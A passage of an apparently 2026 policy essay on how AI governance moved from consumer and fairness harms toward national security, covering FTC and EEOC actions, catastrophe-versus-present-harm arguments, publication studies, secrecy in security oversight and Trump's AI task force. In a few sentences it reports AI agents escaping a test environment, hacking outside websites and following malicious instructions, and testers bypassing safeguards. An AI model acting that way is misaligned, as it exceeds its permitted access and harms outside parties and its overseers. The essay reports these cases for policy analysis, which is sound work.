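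That rule is defensible, since people can write fake reviews with almost any word processor. But the government takes the opposite approach to AI and weapons. CAISI tests models for what a malicious user might do with them, and a dangerous ability counts as a risk before any attack has happened. Officials could reply that a pandemic is worse than a fake review and so justifies acting earlier. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it means consumers get protection only after somebody has lost money.

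The best evidence against the critics came a year later, on 30 September 2026, when the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. A senior official told ABC News that the inquiry concerned possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, and that the agency could formally demand information (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, the agency's chairman under Trump, started the investigation before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV Profit (*US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*). So the investigation was not simply a reaction to that disclosure.

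It's unclear which harms the FTC is looking for. The Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reported the news alongside recent cases in which AI agents went beyond their instructions and hacked outside websites. Those cases worry safety researchers at least as much as consumer advocates. Ethicists would want the agency to look at ordinary products too, such as a chatbot that gives a customer false information about a refund. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, notes that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation or what action might follow. At a minimum, the inquiry shows that the FTC still considers itself responsible for policing consumer harm from AI and will use its powers against the largest laboratories.

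Bank supervisors have kept the subject too. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which oversees national banks, gave its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI, including in credit decisions. It has sections on privacy, compliance and human control over automated decisions. None of its headings mentions fairness, but an examiner who follows it will at least ask how a bank's software decides who gets a loan.

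### Was national security the reason?

Critics say officials use national security to justify neglecting everyday harms. Lutnick's statement on CAISI fits this account badly. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. He was accusing the previous administration of using security as a pretext for regulation, which is almost the opposite of what the critics accuse his own side of doing. He still promised that commercial AI would meet "our national security standards", but he presented the change as a release from rules.

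Opposition to diversity programmes explains the changes on bias much better than the shift to AI security does. The EEOC removed its AI documents together with pages on the rights of LGBTQ workers and a report on unequal opportunity, as Cullen (2025) reported in *EEOC Scrubs Info On LGBTQ Bias, AI, Diversity From Website*. It later scrapped its guidance on workplace harassment, citing Trump's orders, according to The Hill's *Workplace rights agency scraps anti-harassment guidance, citing Trump's orders*. That guidance had nothing to do with AI or foreign threats. The EEOC seems to have removed the AI pages because they were about discrimination.

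The grievance is also older than the shift to AI security. Brookings, a Washington think tank, connects the instruction to NIST with Trump's complaints during his first term that social media platforms were silencing conservatives, when he threatened to regulate the platforms strongly or close them down. On this reading, he is now making the same complaint about AI, and would probably have done so even if no one had worried about AI and bioweapons.

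The campaign against diversity programmes has used the language of threat. In his July 2025 order, Trump described DEI and related ideas as "an existential threat to reliable AI", according to Michigan Public. This is very close to what the Copenhagen School calls a securitizing move, with reliable AI as the thing in danger. But the remedy was a government purchasing rule, which is an ordinary political tool, and the supposed enemy was a set of domestic ideas.

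Deregulation explains most of the other changes. K&L Gates' *The Changing Landscape of AI* (2025), a briefing for employers, attributes the removal of the EEOC and Labor Department documents to Trump's AI order, which also called for a review of policies that might obstruct innovation. The bulletin on wages and family leave was not about diversity, but it did tell businesses to be careful. The Rytr decision and the pressure on states also fit this explanation. The ban on "woke" chatbots does not, since it puts a new condition on companies that sell to the government. The deletion of the FTC's article in favour of open models does not fit either, because the article imposed no requirements. The simplest explanation is that a new chairman was clearing out Khan's work.

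Critics can still make a narrower argument, because security was at least part of the official case for removing rules. Biometric Update describes the aim of Trump's January order as greater competitiveness and stronger national security. This resembles the mechanism that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* proposes. The British renaming gives the argument some support, since a Labour government with no campaign against diversity programmes also dropped bias, although it may have been following Washington. Still, a general wish to beat China doesn't explain why officials deleted pages about discrimination but kept a more demanding banking framework.

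The focus on security does explain which work survived. After the cuts of early 2025, testing of advanced models continued under a remit that named cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. When NIST relaunched its consortium, it restarted the old group on chemical and biological security. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST later planned another, Task Group 8, on monitoring and containing AI agents. The consortium's agreement had dropped the phrase "AI safety" in March 2025, but safety researchers recovered some of the work under the heading of security. Fairness researchers had no similar option, because it is hard to present a biased hiring program as a threat to the nation.

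NIST's plans for responding to AI incidents may yet address these concerns. The agency is considering guidance on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm, alongside its guidance on cyberattacks. It reasons that a technically secure system can still do damage through incorrect outputs or unsafe decisions. A program that wrongly rejects qualified applicants seems to fit that description, but NIST has not said whether it would count as an incident.

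## Does a focus on catastrophe leave out people already being harmed?

Many ethicists think the neglect of bias goes well beyond the Trump administration. In their view, any agenda that starts from catastrophe will rank discrimination, lost wages and wrongly refused benefits near the bottom, however many people suffer from them.

Ethicists argue that a security agenda ranks harms by how bad a single event could be and whether somebody is trying to cause it. Discrimination and wrongful refusals rank low on both because they consist of many separate, mostly moderate losses that nobody is trying to cause. Officials therefore treat them as lesser problems without adding up the losses. The ethicists' main complaint is this omission, so they would need a different objection if an agency calculated the total and still found bioweapons to be the greater harm.

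Some people do rank catastrophe above harms that are already happening. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), co-written with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. When an interviewer asked him about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once humanity is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". The study also describes the frameworks in which AI companies set out the dangers that would trigger extra safeguards. These mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Under most of them, a model that routinely marked down Black job applicants would not trigger the safeguards. The exceptions are Nvidia's framework, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and the AI company Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

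Even some people who find talk of extinction overblown focus on harms that have a perpetrator. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The near-term security risks listed there are cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation, all of which have perpetrators.

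An attacker matters because, as Qi and colleagues pointed out, he can turn a one-in-a-million fault into a certainty. That is a reason to raise the estimated probability of the harm. Once an official has done so, giving the harm extra weight because someone intends it counts the attacker twice.

### A worked example

Suppose that automated systems in one country wrongly turn down a million people a year for jobs, loans or benefits, and that each refusal is as bad as losing a week of healthy life, or about 0.02 of a year. The total loss is equivalent to 20,000 years of healthy life a year. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that kills 10,000 people, each of whom would have lived another 40 years. The attack would take 400,000 years of life, so the expected annual loss is 4,000 years. On these invented numbers, the refusals do five times as much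 expected harm as the attack.

The ranking flips easily when the assumptions change:

| Assumptions | Expected loss from refusals (years) | Expected loss from attack (years) | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20,000 | 4,000 | Refusals |
| The chance of an attack is 10 per cent | 20,000 | 40,000 | Attack |
| Each refusal costs about a day | 3,000 | 4,000 | Attack |
| The attack kills a million people | 20,000 | 400,000 | Attack |
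| The attack kills a million people, but its chance is 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 | Refusals |

If extinction killed eight billion people and each lost 40 years of life, the total would be 320 billion years. Even if wrongful refusals affected 100 million people a year worldwide, a 1 in 160,000 yearly chance of extinction would do as much expected harm. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, expresses roughly this idea, that the larger a possible catastrophe is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. But nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 160,000 from a chance of 1 in 16 million, and at the second figure the refusals are a hundred times worse, so the ranking depends on whose guess is used.

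The table leaves out how much harm a given sum of money could prevent and who bears the loss. If £10 million would prevent 1 per cent of the refusals, it would save 200 years. If the same sum would cut the chance of the original attack from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, it would save 400 years, so a sensible official might work on the attack even though the refusals do more damage. The total is also the same whether a million people each lose one week or 100,000 people, rejected by every employer's software, each lose ten. Ethicists mostly have the second situation in mind, and they think it is worse.

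Experts' priorities depend on how researchers ask the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, asked each to pick the three risks out of 24 that worried them most for the period to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 per cent chose them, and concentration of power came second with 23.5 per cent. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth when experts in the relevant fields rated severity. An agency that worked down the severity list would reach that problem only after 19 others.

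### Who sets the terms

Even before governments founded their safety institutes, critics had asked who should choose the probabilities and decide how much harm a refusal does. Among them were Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), they observed that large AI companies were reportedly funding safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and wanted a "sociotechnical" one, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. For example, a program that sorts hospital patients might pass every laboratory test and still do harm because no nurse has the authority to overrule it.

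That November Lazar helped to organise Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), which brought safety researchers together with people who work on fairness and accountability. But critics on opposing sides objected to attempts to widen the meaning of "safety". Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, told Semafor in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that preventing extinction plainly differs from getting more diverse pictures out of an image generator. He thought the confusion helped people "obsessed with the DEI stuff". Vice President Kamala Harris had defined AI safety to include threats to individuals and communities, but Chen (2023), the policy director of Data & Society, soon complained in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that her speech still centred policy on "safe AI". Solana's view was much closer to the one the US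 government adopted in 2025.

### What safety researchers publish

Silva and Oduro tried to measure whom the field leaves out. Their theory comes from the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the prosperous white man, as if he represented all of humanity. They drew three predictions from it and stated in advance what would refute each one. The first was that research on racial harm would remain absent from the conferences where safety researchers publish. The second was that safety researchers would rely on measurements of models, with little evidence from the people affected. The third was that authors would describe racial harm as bias, even when safety measures had caused it.

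Silva and Oduro collected 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model read each title and abstract and sorted the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. A more detailed second pass confirmed 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers, and recorded what evidence they used and whom they described as harmed. Silva and Oduro checked samples with a second model. Where the two models disagreed, one author chose the label, keeping the original in 96 of 131 cases.

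All three predictions held. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, against 78 per cent of the ethics papers. About 94 per cent of safety papers used automated metrics, and about 1 per cent studied people. Of the 254 papers about race, 55 per cent appeared at three ethics conferences that account for 2.5 per cent of the collection. No safety paper named Black communities in its title or abstract.

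That zero is less striking than it looks, because Silva and Oduro told the model to file most studies of social bias in language models under ethics, which left few papers about race that could have ended up under safety. They acknowledge this and offer three further measures that they consider independent of the labels. But one of these, the number of safety papers that mention race, clearly still depends on which papers the model labeled as safety. The measure of vocabulary is better. Only three of the 254 papers about race describe the harm in the language of safety.

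The study's best evidence is a handful of papers about safety measures that backfired. Researchers found that toxicity filters and alignment training can harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers framed this work as ethics, so an engineer who read only the safety literature could build such a filter and never learn of the problem.

One result is awkward for the claim that catastrophe has taken over. Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters dealt with how models work inside, how to attack them, or how to train them to behave. The conference literature leaves out racial harm, then, without being much about catastrophe either. (The study excludes journals, workshops, preprints and company reports, where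 a good deal of the work on catastrophe may appear.)

### Where the movement came from

Silva and Oduro adopt a historical explanation for the gap from Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. In a 2024 article, Gebru and Torres traced much of AI safety's ancestry to a group of overlapping ideologies they call TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Roughly, adherents hope to improve or surpass humanity through technology, or try to do the most good over the very long run. Gebru and Torres connect these ideologies to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century, which also ranked people by intelligence. They argue that adherents expect superintelligence to bring either paradise or extinction, and therefore give little weight to harms that affect a particular group.

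*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) replies indirectly, by describing a different origin for AI safety. Its review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers found the same concerns that engineers have long had about aircraft, medicines and power stations. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers, which can make a system fail in ordinary use, and only a few dealt with malevolent superintelligence. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh don't deny the movement's connection with longtermism or the criticism it has attracted, but they argue that this connection is a poor way to define a field with older roots.

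A simpler reply is that an idea's origins don't settle whether it is true. If a model can help someone make a virus, it is dangerous no matter who first worried about it. Origins can still explain who gets funding and whose fears are taken seriously, and Gebru and Torres are more persuasive on this point. But the mix of ideas in safety research seems to have changed, judging by Silva and Oduro's own figures. Agent foundations, the most theoretical strand, made up six of the 34 safety papers in 2020 and less than 1 per cent of a far larger total in 2025. The origins of these ideas also explain rather little about the ministers and defence officials behind the shift to security, such as Peter Kyle, who was dismissive of "doomsayers".

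### Is attention a fixed sum?

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. This is true only if attention to one danger reduces attention to the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the claim premise by premise. One premise is that talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused the worry. Even if the talk did attract money to AI, it would not follow that anyone neglected existing harms as a result.

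In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on the public with three online experiments in 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were British and the rest American. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

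In the first experiment, the doomsday headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm by 0.18. In the third experiment, ratings for existential harm rose by a similar amount, 0.25, while those for immediate harm rose by less, and that rise was not statistically significant after adjustment. In every group of that experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

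One result did suggest that doomsday headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read such headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. The effect did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

The experiments give little sign that frightening headlines make people care less about bias or lost jobs. But participants rated each harm separately, so they could raise one rating without lowering another. An agency with a hundred posts has to choose between harms when it hires, because a specialist in biological weapons takes a post that might have gone to a specialist in discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals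 and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. The headlines were also about AI as a catastrophe for humanity, so the experiments don't show how people respond when a minister talks about hostile states.

Silva and Oduro's paper counts are some evidence that safety research need not grow at the expense of ethics research. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. Over the same years, ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of the total, while their number rose from 318 to 1,213. Safety seems to have grown mostly at the expense of general machine learning. Ethics might still have grown faster without competition from safety, and its share at the mainstream conferences fell to 4.2 per cent.

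Nobody has done a comparable count for government budgets. The remit changes in London and Washington are mixed evidence. Britain's institute dropped bias from its remit while it was still very small, which looks like a trade-off, but the changes to NIST's research agreement reduced the emphasis on both safety and fairness.

### Joining the two fields

Several researchers think the ranking itself is a mistake. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) proposes that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whatever the size of the harm. The paper contrasts this with the "Catastrophic Conception", under which the field is mainly about disasters from future systems. It points out that most of the field's techniques have no special connection with disaster. A language model produces hate speech and bomb instructions for the same reason,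 which is that both were in its training data, and a researcher who studies only one will miss something about the other.

One worry is that work on catastrophes would lose its priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would lose only its *automatic* priority and would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it wouldn't. This is fair, but judging projects on their merits means filling in a table like the one above, and people disagree about the numbers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition also leaves out questions that matter greatly to ethicists, such as whether a company should hold so much power and what justice requires for someone a system has already hurt. They say themselves that these are not questions about reducing harm. Even so, the definition is close to DSIT's original plan for the British institute, and a body with "security"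 in its name will find it harder to adopt.

Another way to connect the fields is to treat present harms as a cause of future disasters. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing systems can make other existential risks worse. This would give someone who cares only about extinction a reason to care about today's AI. But on this view, a person being refused a benefit matters only because it could contribute to a larger disaster, which is close to what the ethicists were objecting to.

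Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want a field that welcomes people who don't accept the case for existential risk, and they think that tying safety to extinction puts some of them off. Their review shows that such people already do much of the work. The breadth is partly a product of their method, however. They searched for papers on AI containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", which brings in a lot of ordinary engineering. Silva and Oduro put most of that engineering in a separate category and found a narrow field. The two studies disagree about what to call safety more than about what researchers do. (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also finished their search in November 2023, before most of the growth in papers about large language models.)

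Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences. About 83 per cent of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. Of the pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9 per cent were connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5 per cent when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random.

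The gap is real but smaller than it looks from the headline figure. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had work that mixed the two vocabularies, so they don't belong purely to either camp. Roytburg and Miller warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people, since the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was still 53 per cent when the ethics and safety labels were shuffled, so most of that concentration comes from the structure of the network rather than any quarrel between ethics and safety.

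They recommend shared tests, such as one that requires a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. Such a test would probably have caught the filters that penalise African American English. Silva and Oduro are warier of a merger, because they fear that people will read their findings as a case for absorbing research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms".

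## Does treating AI as a security matter make oversight more secret?

Critics also argue that the public learns less about AI once officials treat it as a security matter. This is true of the United States in late 2026, but American intelligence agencies were already secretive about AI before the shift to AI security. In an October 2024 memorandum, President Biden told them to disclose a little more. Civil-liberties groups attacked the memorandum as too weak, and President Trump revoked it in June 2026.

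### How the public loses information

Officials can classify test results or the way an agency uses a model, so that anyone who leaks them risks prosecution. In *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2024) directed the US AI Safety Institute to lead unclassified tests of advanced models and other agencies to run classified tests in their own fields. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, explained in the online law journal Just Security that the National Security Agency (NSA), for example, was to test in secret how well models could mount cyberattacks. The memorandum also had a classified annex, which dealt partly with adversaries' use of AI.

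Lawmakers can also exempt security agencies from rules that would have produced public records. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, including those run by private contractors. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, a public body that uses AI to decide who gets benefits will have to register the system in an EU database, but an intelligence agency won't have to register one it uses to decide whom to watch. If police also use a system against ordinary crime, the exemption no longer applies.

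The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) made a similar exception in April 2025. Its new rules require agencies to manage the risks of high-impact AI and appoint a chief AI officer, according to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025). But those rules, and a companion memorandum on buying AI, do not cover national security systems, which are broadly the computer systems that agencies use for intelligence, military command and classified information. OMB's 2024 rules also contained national-security exceptions and waivers. The ACLU objected to them, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, warned that they could create a "two-tiered approach" with weak protections for national security uses.

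Testing agreements between institutes and laboratories also keep information from the public. In August 2024 the US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release, but the announcement did not include the text. When the British institute published its first technical results in May 2024, it called the five models it had tested Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. It reported that prompts could easily bypass the safeguards on all five, but not which companies had made the models. Because the testing is voluntary, a laboratory that dislikes publicity can refuse to take part. According to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), the framework that Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up for assessing models' hacking ability is also voluntary.

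Finally, freedom-of-information laws have exemptions. American agencies can withhold classified records and companies' confidential business information, and a report on a secret test of a commercial model could be exempt on both grounds. In April 2024 the ACLU sued the NSA, alleging that it had failed to disclose documents about its use of AI, according to a Bloomberg Law report that the pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2024) reposted as *ACLU Sues NSA, Defense Department for AI Spy Program Records*. Such lawsuits sometimes work, and one has revealed military contracts with AI laboratories. British law gives intelligence agencies' information more protection, exempting anything they supplied to another public body, which probably covers some of AISI's work with them.

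### What Biden's memorandum allowed and banned

Before October 2024, the United States had no government-wide rules for AI in national security systems. In July 2024, the Brennan Center (2024) published a letter complaining that, despite pledges of transparency, the public knew little about the AI that security agencies were using.

Biden's detailed rules were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It banned nine uses of AI and listed seven others that agencies had to presume were "high-impact", which meant those uses were allowed only with safeguards.

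| Subject | Banned | High-impact |
|---|---|---|
| Rights | Tracking people solely because they exercised their rights; unlawfully burdening free speech or access to a lawyer; unlawful discrimination | Uses that OMB already considered risky, such as facial recognition, if they took place in the US, affected US persons or bore on immigration |
| Personal traits | Inferring religion, race or politics from biometrics alone; detecting emotions without a lawful and justified reason | Identifying or tracking people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or police action |
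| Watchlists | None | Classifying someone as a terrorist or other threat |
| Immigration | Making the final decision on someone's status | Influencing that decision |
| Intelligence reports | Issuing reports based solely on AI without a warning | Using AI as the only means of producing finished analysis |
| Weapons | Estimating civilian casualties without rigorous testing and trained oversight; removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons | Handling chemical, biological or nuclear materials that could become weapons; running malicious software that rewrites its own code without oversight |

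A separate Defense Department directive covered autonomous weapons.

Before using a high-impact system, an agency had to weigh its benefits against its risks and test it in realistic conditions. Where practicable, somebody outside the development team had to review it. The agency also had to look for harmful bias, for instance by checking whether the system was less accurate for some demographic groups. In his memorandum, Biden likewise told the US AI Safety Institute to include discrimination and bias in its voluntary tests where appropriate. The president's national-security staff had written these provisions, which is evidence against the idea that a security agenda necessarily neglects bias.

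An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these safeguards, though not the bans, for up to a year at a time. The officer had to conclude in writing that following the rule would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer had to consult civil-liberties officials or other colleagues, but did not need their consent. The department head and the president's national security adviser had to be told of each waiver within three days.

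The public was to see much less of this. Agencies had to publish the total number of waivers each year and any uses they added to the two lists, though they could put sensitive additions in a classified annex. The inventory of high-impact systems went to the national security adviser. Civil-liberties officers had to explain every waiver in their regular reports, but only as far as protecting intelligence sources and methods allowed. If those explanations gave little detail, a reader might learn that the intelligence agencies had a dozen active waivers, but not which safeguards they had waived or for what.

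### The objections

Patrick Toomey of the ACLU acknowledged in Just Security that the memorandum took some useful steps, but he thought it let security agencies police themselves. His example was the ban on tracking people "solely" because they had exercised their rights. An agency that wants to watch a protester can nearly always find another reason, and Toomey argued that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had long gotten around similar restrictions in this way.

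He also objected that the rules gave people no right to be told when AI had harmed them and no way to seek redress. The framework's treatment of federal employees strengthens his case. If AI contributed to a decision against an employee, the framework required the agency to tell them, as far as the law allowed, and to provide an appeal where practicable. A traveller whom the same kind of system had put on a watchlist got nothing comparable. There is a good reason to treat them differently, because telling a suspect about a watchlist may ruin an investigation. Toomey accepted that the timing and content of a notice could depend on the circumstances, but not that national security removed the need for one.

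Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center approved of several of the safeguards, including a duty to check the quality of the data, but she expected the work to happen "almost entirely behind closed doors". Outsiders could not tell whether a given programme came under the security framework or OMB's civilian rules, so they could not judge whether an agency was following the right rules. She also doubted that internal watchdogs would do much. In her account, the two at the Department of Homeland Security had consistently failed to stop religious profiling and intelligence reports on journalists.

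Deeks calls AI in security agencies a "double black box" because even experts struggle to explain what the algorithms do, and the agencies use them in secret operations. She gave Biden's team considerable credit but noted that the memorandum did not require agencies to report anything to Congress. Toomey complained that neither document mentioned the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog. Both were right about the wording but somewhat understated the oversight. A 2007 law already requires civil-liberties officers to send their reports to Congress and the board, and those reports had to cover waivers. Patel knew about the reports and was waiting to see how much they would contain, since earlier ones had often been sanitised.

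Not everyone in the discussion wanted stricter rules. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned against restricting American agencies too far when China would ignore the same limits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote Biden's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", thought the documents protected people more than they had to. He admitted that the blueprint contained an exception for national security.

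### Is the memorandum still in force?

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". The framework was part of that guidance, so the nine bans, the high-impact list and the annual count of waivers were rescinded too.

Trump's new memorandum bars security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance. The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little because the law already forbids it, though two of Biden's nine bans had the same weakness. The loss of Biden's procedures matters more, because they told agencies what to test, who had to approve an exception and what to publish about it. The new memorandum leaves those matters to a later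 policy.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, makes this complaint in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). It also objects that Trump wrote of the privacy of "American citizens", when constitutional and privacy protections cover many non-citizens too. The wording is worrying, but the same paragraph of the memorandum requires agencies to respect the Constitution.

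Trump ordered officials to issue the later policy and a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. They must make the policy as consistent with OMB's civilian rules as they think appropriate, and it could restore some of Biden's safeguards. Trump's memorandum does not require a public count of waivers, though it includes plans to publish some guidance and methods for testing AI.

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the June order and memorandum as signs of a more cautious approach after a period when technology companies were relatively unrestricted. This is compatible with EPIC's complaint, because the government can watch the laboratories more closely while the public sees less of what the government does. Frazier (2024), in *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex*, predicted that the substance of Biden's memorandum would probably last even if its form did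 not. He was right about the push to use AI in military and intelligence work, but the safeguards have not lasted as well.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the leaders of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and others, CNN reported in *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). The force's chair is Jay Clayton, who oversees the American intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence. He now also leads discussions on domestic technology and economic policy, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026).

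The White House released few details, so most of what is known about the group comes from press accounts of its charter. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, the previous AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government. The Italian news site Notizie.it also lists the NSA and the health department.

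The force has 120 days, until early 2027, to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Wiles can then extend its term or give its work to another body. The report must cover cybersecurity, standards for advanced models, the dangers of excessive regulation and risks to civil liberties. Neither account of the charter mentions a duty to publish the report.

An intelligence chief now leads a group whose subjects include farming, transport and banking, which is close to what the critics feared. None of the members named so far represents a civil-liberties body. Still, Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects investors largely by making companies disclose information, and he has cited its methods as a model for AI. Under its charter, the group is reportedly also to consider whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about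 security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Such a requirement would reduce dependence on voluntary agreements, but the public would benefit only if the government passed on what it learned.

On 5 November the Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton. The task force's job is to protect American AI from foreign states, international criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its stated job does not include checking how the government itself uses AI.

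### Would openness help attackers?

Officials have good reason to keep some findings secret. If a tester discovers prompts that get a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, publishing them would help anyone who wanted to grow it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this an information hazard, meaning a risk that comes from spreading true information. Software engineers similarly tend to tell a company about a flaw first and the public once it has been fixed.

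But besides the prompts, the tester knows that the test took place, that the safeguard failed and perhaps whether the company released the model anyway. A legislator needs all of these facts to judge whether voluntary testing works, and an attacker can usually do very little with them.

The institutes have shown that they can publish their findings while withholding dangerous details. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint test of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their report named the model and said that the American testers had got past its safeguards in most cases, but it left out the dangerous answers. In September 2025 OpenAI described two flaws that CAISI had found in its ChatGPT Agent, which could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI had already fixed them, within one business day of learning about them. Biden's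 framework made a similar distinction for intelligence agencies by providing for a public count of waivers.

The reply is stronger in some other cases. A test result alone can be dangerous if criminals can learn from it which chatbot is best at virology. Delaying publication solves this if the company can fix the model first, but not if people have already downloaded copies they can run themselves. An adversary could also use a full list of tests to see what nobody had tested. Intelligence agencies add that a rival can combine many harmless facts into a harmful one. This is sometimes true, but it could justify withholding almost anything.

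None of this explains very well why the models in May 2024 were identified by colour instead of name. Every model had failed the test of safeguards, so the names would not have helped an attacker choose a weak one, but they might have embarrassed the companies. It may be sensible to keep the companies happy in exchange for access, but that is a commercial reason for secrecy and officials should describe it as one.

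Both institutes publish a fair amount. AISI has released research papers, its testing software, its report on trends in frontier AI and the October 2026 investigation of Mythos 5. In September 2025 CAISI published a detailed evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on one of these models were about 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions. These publications are mostly about companies' models. Toomey and Patel most wanted information about how the NSA and the immigration authorities use AI, and neither institute has the job of auditing that.

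## Does it widen the state's power to watch people?

Language models could help police, military and intelligence agencies get much more out of the personal data they already hold or buy. Governments and AI companies have also begun to collect information about who uses AI, to keep it from dangerous people. Critics often blame both developments on the shift to AI security, although American agencies were buying citizens' data years before it. Most of the checks on AI users are recent, but AI safety is among their official reasons.

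### Data that agencies buy

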